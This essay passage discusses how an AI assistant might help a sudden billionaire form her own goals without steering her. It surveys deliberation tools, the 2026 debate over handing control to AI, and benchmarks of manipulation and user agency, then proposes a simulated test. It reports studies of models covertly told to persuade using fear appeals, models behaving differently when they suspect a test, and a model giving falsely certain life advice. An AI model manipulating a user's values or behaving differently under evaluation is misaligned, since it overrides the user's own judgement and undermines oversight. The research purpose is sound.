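US law gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, because a salesperson can get a "yes" that the buyer soon regrets. The two-week wait before Mara confirms a large order could likewise keep her from acting on a passing mood or a short-lived shift in values like the one Rahman and colleagues measured. During the wait, the assistant should not keep sending her pictures of the hospital she has provisionally chosen, because that would renew the influence the wait is meant to let fade.

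Mara could use the time to talk to people who might disagree with her. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says that people with total power are less likely to reflect on their values in good ways, because such reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Wiblin adds that people who become wealthy stop getting the ordinary pushback that sharpens their ideas. Both rely on general observation rather than a study, but the worry fits Mara well because many of the people she meets from now on will hope for some of the money.

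The assistant could find Mara two experts with opposite views and pay each a fixed fee, whatever she decides. They should sometimes speak to her without the assistant present, so that she can ask what they think of its advice. If the assistant selected every adviser, it could use them to steer her, so her sister might choose one. Her sister may know little about forests, but she would notice if Mara had started to repeat promotional language.

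A written record would help all of these people check how a goal developed. When Mara adopts a goal, she could note her reasons, the alternatives she had seen, who first suggested it and what would change her mind. An entry might read: "I want to spend up to $2 billion on protecting wilderness because nobody can rebuild an old forest. The assistant suggested my visit. I would reconsider if the land would be safe without my money." If the government protected the land a year later, she would know that one of her main reasons no longer applied. An adviser could also see whether every goal began with a suggestion from the assistant.

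People tend to defend what they have chosen, and a written record may strengthen that tendency. Mara could put a review date on each entry and ask one of her advisers to argue against the entry on that day.

### Deliberation in a group

A family or a country has to combine its members' thinking as well as support it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for this purpose in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works in several steps:

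1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group as a whole.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The members criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

In the experiments, 5,734 UK participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population produced similar results.

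The small country that discovered gas could use such a system to find out what its citizens agree on. But the participants in the experiments began by writing down an opinion, and many citizens would not have one about the new money. They might adopt a persuasive group statement before considering alternatives. It would be safer to let them learn about the options and argue in smaller groups first, and to publish the objections beside the statement.

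Members of a group may also come to agree on less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people with different values all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once they have enough of both, they turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may differ far more about that. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

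Apparent agreement can come from pressure too. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most of its members now disapprove of polygamy. If Mara's relatives all came to favor the hospital, some of them might have been thinking about who controlled the fund. She could ask them to write down their views separately, without names, and have someone outside the family collect them.

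### Reflection without end

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend as long as it needed working out which future was best, before taking any irreversible step towards it. The economist Robin Hanson objects that holding everyone back for so long would require something like a world government, which might then be very hard to remove.

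MacAskill's more recent proposal, "viatopia", is a state of society from which people could steer towards something very good without yet knowing what it is. He compares it to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for making decisions and left room for experiments. Mara could similarly use part of the fund to set up a foundation whose charter requires the trustees to try several kinds of project and reconsider its purpose every five years.

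Mara could always think for longer, but that would not necessarily bring her closer to an answer. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points. Better facts and reasoning would remove some disagreements, but people who made no factual or logical mistakes could still end up with very different values, as the two idealised Maras did.

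She therefore needs a rule for when to stop deliberating. On the same scale as before, suppose another month of thought has a 10 percent chance of changing her decision, and a change would improve the result by 4 points. The expected gain is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. If the delay would make the result 0.5 points worse, because people are waiting for the clinics, she should decide now. These numbers would be rough guesses, and in the first few weeks she could not make even those. She could still set a date during those weeks for committing a small part of the fund, and leave the rest open.

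Some people do not want open-ended reflection, and they may have good reason. Forethought distinguishes between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting to do some particular thing that one happens to think is best. Someone with the first motive would change her plans if she learned that something else was better. Someone with the second might help a friend because he is her friend, and would keep helping him even if she learned of a better use for her time. If Mara wants to thank the town where she grew up, her reason may still hold even if clinics elsewhere would provably save more lives. The assistant should make sure that she knows about the clinics, but it need not keep reopening the question.

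### Ending a hard choice by committing to it

After months of visits and reflection, Mara may still be unable to rank the city hospital and the rural clinics. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one of the options. Mara would commit herself to the clinics and become someone on whom their patients have a special claim. That commitment would give her a new reason to choose them. Chang contrasts this with drifting, such as taking a job because it was the easiest one to get.

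Chang holds that commitment can create a reason only where the other reasons don't settle the choice, so Mara can't create a reason for any choice she likes, however foolish. Committing herself to a thief would not make it right to let the thief steal the fund's money, because she has plenty of reasons against it.

Chang therefore thinks machines should hand hard choices back to people, which is the "human in the loop" in the title of her later essay. If an assistant picks at random instead, Mara gets a project she hasn't committed to, and she may be less willing to stay with it when the nurses quit.

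The assistant would have to recognise a hard choice, though, and Mara's hesitation over one would look much the same as hesitation because she lacks information or has not yet formed the relevant standards. If it handed her the choice on the first evening, she could pick the hospital and call that a commitment while knowing almost nothing about what she had turned down. Before leaving the choice to her, it should check whether new facts or a trial would change her mind. And if it had quietly removed fifty other options to arrive at the last two, Mara would commit herself only within limits that it had set.

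### When the principal wants to be told

Mara may get tired of deliberating and say, "Just tell me what you would do." If the assistant answered with another question, it would irritate her and withhold something she had clearly asked for. People ask doctors and lawyers the same thing, and good ones often answer.

The assistant could give her its recommendation with its reasons, its main doubts and the best case for a different choice. It could also say which parts rest on evidence and which on a judgement about what matters. For example, it might be confident that the clinics would save more lives than the hospital, but admit that she can't work out from the data how to weigh lives against a forest. An open recommendation leaves her freer than a series of hints, because she knows that it is advice and can reject it.

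AI companies have written rules that bear on such requests. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, except where errors would be severe or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. It regards influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Users may rely on Claude for many things, as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

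OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the early 2025 version, says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The announcement also describes a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Most of the Model Spec's guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override.

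The two companies want much the same thing from an assistant that talks to Mara, but they pursue it differently. If she told it to stop asking questions and choose a project, OpenAI's approach would give more weight to her right to customise its behaviour, while Anthropic's would leave more to the model's judgement about whether she would later approve of depending on the assistant. Either approach could go wrong because her goals are unformed. She might switch off a useful safeguard because she was tired, or Claude might have to guess what she would endorse on reflection when she could reach several different conclusions.

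Written rules are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should let superintelligent AI decide its future, a much larger version of Mara's request. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He added that people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed that it was good. In November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as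 a statement of his own views.

Critics call support for such a transfer "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a defence of it by the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. She also finds it strange that developers have no clearer idea of what they want these machines to do for people. In that respect, humanity would be in Mara's position, with vast new means and few settled goals.

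In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover.

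Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he accepted AI completing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but thought the governing of society should remain subject to democratic processes, even if AI could govern more efficiently. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. The news site Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

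Observers disagree about how much the reply settled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Connor Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the denial fits Amodei's public record and the original report was uncharitable. But he also finds that critics of handover have no stable plan of their own, apart from not building superintelligent AI.

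Amodei's distinction works well when a task comes with a goal. If Mara asks a car to take her to the airport, she has already decided where to go. If she asks her assistant to "spend the fund well", the task includes deciding what the money is for, so an assistant that completed the whole task would also choose her goals. The comparison with self-driving cars fails for a similar reason. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and engineers can count them, but no comparable count would show whether a forest was a better choice than a music school.

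Mara can still delegate many tasks to the assistant, such as guarding the fund against fraud, checking builders' invoices and finding the cheapest reliable supplier of a vaccine, because she can say what success would be in each case. She could even let it divide $100 million among malaria programmes for one year, according to how many lives they save, with a report that both her lawyer and her sister can follow.

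## How an assistant's behaviour toward such a principal could be tested

If Mara decides after a year that she wants to protect wilderness, she can't find out what she would have wanted with a different assistant. Researchers could get closer to an answer by running the same year many times with a simulated principal, a program (usually a language model) that plays the person. Several benchmarks (standard tests for scoring models) already use simulated users, but they usually give the user a goal before the conversation begins.

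### Leaving decisions to the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviours that support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape her future through her own actions. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500 that were suitable and varied. Another model scored each reply by deducting points from ten.

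| Behaviour | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | The user has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant should respect the value. | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | The user's message contains one false statement. | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. | 39.2% |
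| Encourage learning | A student asks for guidance without the solution. | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a close personal or professional relationship. | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | The user leaves out something crucial. | 24.2% |

When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, their average marks agreed moderately well with those the model gave. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting odd values. When asked about a major life decision, most models expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

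That last test is the closest to Mara's situation, but it ends after a single reply, so it can't detect a goal that builds up over twenty replies. The test for value manipulation checks whether an assistant respects a value that the user has stated. Mara has none to state about most uses of the fund, so an assistant could get a perfect score on that test and still give her a new goal.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted these tests to conversations of up to six turns and ran them on ten newer models. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7 percent of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8 percent. These figures are not comparable with the older scores, because the new version marks each behaviour as present or absent and its simulated users pressure the assistant.

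In one conversation, a simulated user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against an offer in another city. The model began with questions and a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A test that checked only the final reply would have missed the lapse. The benchmark scores the instruction as a failure. However, people who ask for an opinion often deserve one, and the model's false certainty seems worse than its decision to answer.

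Another group of tests in *ImpactBench* checks whether models impose their own judgement on a user's planning. All ten models showed undesirable behaviour in every one of these conversations. That would be alarming for Mara, but such uniform failure may mean that the criteria are too strict to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

### Preferences that emerge in conversation

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates travellers who start with a vague request. GPT-4o plays the traveller and reveals a preference, always indirectly, when the assistant asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. The assistant then searches flights, hotels and restaurants and chooses among them.

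On average across 11 models, answers matched all of a traveller's wishes only about 20 percent of the time. When models could choose only one option of each kind, GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 0.33 out of 1. When it could offer several, its score rose to 0.71 because it could cover more guesses, although it uncovered only 15 percent of the preferences, down from 27 percent. An assistant that sent Mara a long list of projects could similarly score higher on such a test without understanding her any better.

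The program has the full list of the travellers' aims from the start, and nothing the assistant does can change it, although the aims seem to emerge as the travellers talk. *UserRL* (2025) later turned the travel test into one of eight environments for training assistants. In another, the assistant completes its task by changing the simulated user's attitude, so training there rewards influence directly.

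*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes the nearest existing test to Mara's case. Its simulated shoppers cannot answer some questions until they have learned something. Someone buying hiking boots may know her budget, but need to see a few pairs before she knows which style she likes, and need tread depth explained before she can have a view on it. The assistant has five turns to help and then recommends five items for the shopper to choose from.

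In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. All needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Afterwards, they could state a preference in 85 percent of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75 percent of those where they had asked for an explanation. The examples helped people answer, but the study did not test whether different examples would have led to different answers.

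None of the five models tested led shoppers to the right item more than 56 percent of the time in any product category, or helped them develop more than 54 percent of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had all the preferences in advance, but shoppers chose the right item only 27.6 percent of the time after a conversation with it. The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything.

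The right item was always one that a real customer had bought or rated highly, so the shopper's final preferences were set in advance. She also never revised a preference once she had formed it. An assistant could fail to develop her preferences, but it couldn't lead her to want something else. Mara's fund has no right use listed in advance, so her test would have to work without a predetermined answer.

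### Tests of manipulation

Tests of manipulation measure how people change. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

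In the policy discussions, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8 percent did when it was given only the goal. Using more of these techniques did not reliably change more minds, and people were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an assistant had changed Mara's goals.

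Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers grouped anyone who started at 50 with those who already leaned towards the model's side, and counted any movement towards that side as a stronger belief. But someone like Mara might choose 50 because she has no view. If the conversation then persuaded her, the researchers would record her new belief as a strengthened one.

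Google DeepMind (2026) uses such tests to track whether models have reached an exploratory danger threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. An assistant that gradually turned Mara into a builder of hospitals would probably not reach it, because nobody would be misusing the assistant and building hospitals is not a severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice came closer to testing a case like Mara's because it asked people weeks later what they had done, although its participants brought problems they already had.

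### A hundred copies of Mara

The test below is an original proposal, and nobody has run it. Like the benchmarks, it uses simulated people, but gives them no goal for their new money.

1. The researchers write a detailed history for a simulated Mara, with her job, her debts, her sister, and things she has enjoyed or hated. It contains nothing about how she would use ten billion dollars.
2. They make 100 copies of her for each assistant in the comparison, and save one extra copy that never meets an assistant.
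3. All the other copies learn about the fund on the same simulated morning.
4. Each group of 100 gets a different assistant. One keeps options open, one extrapolates, one supports deliberation, and one is an ordinary chatbot. Another group gets a silent assistant that does nothing. The ordinary chatbot also gets a second group, to show how much the results vary by chance.
5. The copies live through a simulated year. A separate program supplies the same outside events to all of them, such as letters from charities and an offer of building land.
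6. The researchers record each copy's goals at the start and after a week, a month, six months and a year.
7. A program that does not know which assistant a copy had sorts the answers into categories chosen in advance. These include "no goal yet" and "cannot compare".

The experiments on preference construction suggest that recording a goal could help create it. In a simulation, the researchers can avoid this by duplicating a copy of Mara, questioning the duplicate and then deleting it, while the first copy carries on without having heard the question. They can also ask one duplicate to choose between projects and another to divide a budget. If the two answers conflict, the copy probably has no settled goal.

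Another group of copies should have a firm goal in their history, such as a lifelong wish to found a nursing school. A good assistant would recognise this goal and start helping to found the school. Without this group, the test could reward an assistant that treated everyone as undecided.

### Four measures of influence

**Dependence on the assistant.** The first measure compares the final goals of two groups. Let P(g) be the share of copies with goal g in one group and Q(g) the share in the other. The total variation distance between them is

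TV = ½ Σ |P(g) − Q(g)|

The total variation distance between two groups runs from 0, if they have the same mix of goals, to 1, if they have no goal in common. Suppose 70 of the 100 copies using one assistant choose to set up a foundation, and 40 of the 100 using another assistant do so. If the researchers count every other answer as "something else", the distance is ½(|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30. At least 30 of the 100 copies in one group would have to change their answer to make the groups match.

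The measured distance depends on how the choices are categorised. If the other 30 copies in the first group all chose wilderness and the other 60 in the second all chose a hospital, separate categories would give a distance of ½(0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60) = 0.60. But more categories also mean more variation by chance. With two about equally popular categories, two groups of 100 that had the same assistant would typically differ by about 0.06. With ten equally popular categories, they would differ by about 0.17, and groups of 1,000 would be needed to reduce that to about 0.05.

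A large distance shows that the choice of assistant mattered, but not that either assistant did anything wrong. For example, one might have corrected a false belief about costs. The distance could also be small, or even 0, if both assistants came from the same language model and both favoured foundations. Comparing each with the silent assistant would help to reveal this shared bias.

**Dependence on order.** For the second measure, the researchers duplicate the same copies of Mara just before the assistant makes its first suggestions. One set hears about a hospital first and a forest last, and the other hears the suggestions in reverse order. If 60 of 100 copies choose the hospital when it comes first and 45 of 100 do when it comes last, the distance between the two sets of choices is 0.15, counting all other choices as one category.

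This measure can reveal influence that the first one misses, such as the influence of the assistant that tosses a coin to choose between wilderness and the arts. The first measure would be close to 0 if copies with the silent assistant also split evenly between the two. But if the coin-tossing assistant promotes whichever cause it mentions first, reversing the order would reverse nearly every copy's goal.

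**Approval by both selves.** At the end of the year, a separate program writes a plain summary of how a copy's goals changed and what happened to the money. The final Mara and a duplicate of the Mara saved at the start both read it. Each can approve, object or say she has no view. The score is the share of cases in which both approve.

If 90 of the 100 later selves approve, but only 55 of those have an earlier self who also approves, the score is 55 percent. The test needs both approvals because an assistant could get the later self's by making her easy to please, or the earlier self's by keeping her as she was. The researchers should report "no view" separately from an objection, because the earlier Mara may have no opinion about wilderness. The summary should also describe how the assistant behaved, since she might accept the new goal but object to twenty replies about nothing else.

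**Actions that Mara can undo.** The last measure is the share of the assistant's actions in the first month that are reversible, both by number and by amount of money. The researchers define "reversible" before the test, for example as something Mara could undo within 30 days for less than 1 percent of the action's cost.

The share of actions that are reversible can differ greatly from the share of money that is. Suppose the assistant puts $100 million into each of nine investments that Mara can easily sell, and gives $2.1 billion to a foundation. Nine of its ten actions are reversible, but only 30 percent of the money is. Some irreversible actions, such as announcing the fund to the newspapers, cost almost nothing, so the researchers should also list them individually. They should separately count actions that Mara ordered and later confirmed, because a good assistant should let her close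 off options herself.

### Why silence would win

The silent assistant would do extremely well on these measures, even though it would let a thief empty the fund. Its distance from itself is 0. It makes no suggestions, so their order can't matter. It takes no irreversible actions, and neither version of Mara could complain that it had misled her. Kanwal and Tran made a similar objection to ParetoUD.

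The test therefore has to score usefulness as well. The researchers could plant a fraud attempt, an error in a builder's invoice and an urgent request from a malaria programme, and check whether the assistant tells Mara about each. They could quiz a duplicate of each copy on what the main kinds of project cost and would achieve. They could also check whether the copies with a lifelong goal made progress towards it. The assistant should not earn points merely because an undecided copy forms a goal, since that would reward it for hurrying her.

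Adding usefulness and influence into a single score would hide the trade-off between them, so it would be better to set a minimum for usefulness and compare only the assistants that reach it. If the minimum was 70 percent on the quiz and copies with the silent assistant answered 40 percent correctly, the silent assistant would be excluded. An assistant with 80 percent and a distance of 0.12 would beat one with 85 percent and a distance of 0.40, unless the extra influence came from better information.

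Developers should not train an assistant directly on these scores. An assistant trained to have a low order effect, for example, might learn to make suggestions so dull that none affected anyone. Sturgeon and colleagues give the same warning about their benchmark, which they designed to diagnose problems.

### Can a language model play someone undecided?

The simulated Mara is the weakest part of the design. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users resembled one another more than the people did. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. A simulated Mara with these habits might announce a goal on the first evening, accept whatever plan the assistant drew up, and approve of it a year later. The test would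 then exaggerate both the assistant's influence and her approval.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also warns that simulated users cannot fully capture hesitation, which is a large part of Mara's test. Reviewers may miss this problem when they read the conversations. Experts rated about 81 percent of a sample from *ImpactBench* as somewhat or very realistic, but a conversation can look realistic even if a real person would have changed her mind less, or later.

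*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users also made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Mara's test should therefore use several models to play the principal, and researchers should trust a ranking of assistants only if it holds for most of those models.

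A designer could try to keep Mara undecided by storing her goals in a separate record, as Saracay and colleagues did with their shoppers' preferences. The record would start empty, and the language model's replies could draw only on its contents. This would stop her from announcing a goal too soon, but the designer would need a rule for how experiences fill the record. If the rule moved her halfway towards each cause she encountered, an order effect would be certain, and the test would measure only the designer's assumption.

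Researchers could check a simulated Mara against what they already know about people. If a first figure shifted the copies' prices about as much as it shifted people's in the anchoring replications, researchers would have some reason to trust the copies. If it shifted them several times as much, the copies would be far too easy to influence. The check would need new products and new figures, since the original experiments are probably in the language models' training data.

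They should also check the measures themselves. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for four existing methods of judging simulated users, by planting ten kinds of fault and checking whether the scores fell. One fault made users state requirements at the start that would otherwise have come up later, and another made them favour a particular assistant. None of the four methods detected more than six faults, and none detected the favouritism. The researchers then built a method that detected all ten. Mara's test could include an assistant secretly instructed to promote foundations. If the test's four measures did not expose it, they would be unlikely to expose an assistant that had the same bias unintentionally.

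### If the assistant notices the test

An assistant might be more careful with a simulated Mara because it suspects a test. A hospital administrator who suddenly controls ten billion dollars is an obvious reason for suspicion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks the relevant ability, "situational awareness", which is roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances.

The researchers could write two versions of the story with the same sum of money, one more believable than the other, and see whether the assistant behaves differently. They could also use more ordinary events, such as a $3 million inheritance or the sale of a family business. A difference in behaviour between the $10 billion and $3 million stories would be harder to interpret, because an assistant has good reason to be more careful with more money. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a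 test would also help, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

Simulation can also make an assistant look worse. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently. So even if an assistant never suspected it was being tested, its behaviour with the copies might not match its behaviour with Mara.

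### From a month to ten years

A short test can miss slow influence. Suppose an assistant moves two more copies in every hundred towards a foundation each month. After one month, the distance would be 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance differences of about 0.06, but after a year it would be 0.24. Influence may also be worthwhile only over certain lengths of time, as in one of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Researchers should therefore run the test for several lengths of time.

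In a longer simulation, a program can prompt the copies as if ten years had passed, but they will not have grown bored with meetings, lost a friend or watched a clinic fail. Their later goals will reflect what the language model has learned about how people's lives tend to go, and hardly any of those people had ten billion dollars. The simulated year is probably best for comparing assistants, and it would be a poor guide to what any real person will want in ten years.

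### A study with real people

A human study could show whether the simulation ranks assistants correctly. People who have just received an inheritance, a lottery prize or the proceeds of a business would be closest to Mara, but they are scarce and hard to recruit quickly. Students without a career plan are much easier to find. A study would need about 390 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how many choose a given path, such as 45 percent against 55. Running a large trial with students and a smaller one with windfall recipients would be more informative than running either alone.

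The researchers would randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, an assistant that supports deliberation, or a workbook with similar questions, and would vary the order of the suggestions. They would ask half of each group about their goals at the start and after one month, six months and two years, and the other half only at two years, always accepting "I don't know" as an answer. They need the second half because they can't observe the same person both with and without the earlier interviews. If the two halves had noticeably different goals at two years, the earlier interviews had probably helped to shape people's goals.

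A person's earlier self can't come back to judge the result either, so participants could write down at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which would worry them, then reread this with a friend two years later. Before the results came in, the researchers would run the simulation with students whose histories were similar to the participants' and publish its predictions. If the simulated students responded to the assistants very differently from the real ones, the researchers would have little reason to trust the simulated Mara.

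The Google DeepMind study is a useful model for running such a test ethically. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised it, the supplements and investment funds were fictitious, and only small bonuses were at stake. At the end, participants watched a video that explained the deception and took a quiz that checked they had understood it. Explaining afterwards that a supplement never existed is fairly easy, but no explanation can give back two years spent on the wrong degree or a fortune donated to the wrong cause.

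A study of real goals would therefore need stricter limits. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the assistant might affect what they want, even if this makes them more careful than usual. The assistant should have no hidden aim and no access to participants' money. Everyone should be able to consult an independent adviser, and the researchers should stop the trial if one group starts making choices that its members regret. Windfall recipients need extra protection, since a list of them would be valuable to fraudsters and many will have received the money because someone died.

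These limits rule out testing a manipulative assistant on people making real decisions about their lives. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for psychological manipulation over many turns, used a language model in place of the human user for this reason. Researchers could likewise test the assistant that secretly promotes foundations on a simulated user, and compare only honest assistants in the human study. Nobody could then directly check the simulation's predictions about the most harmful assistants.
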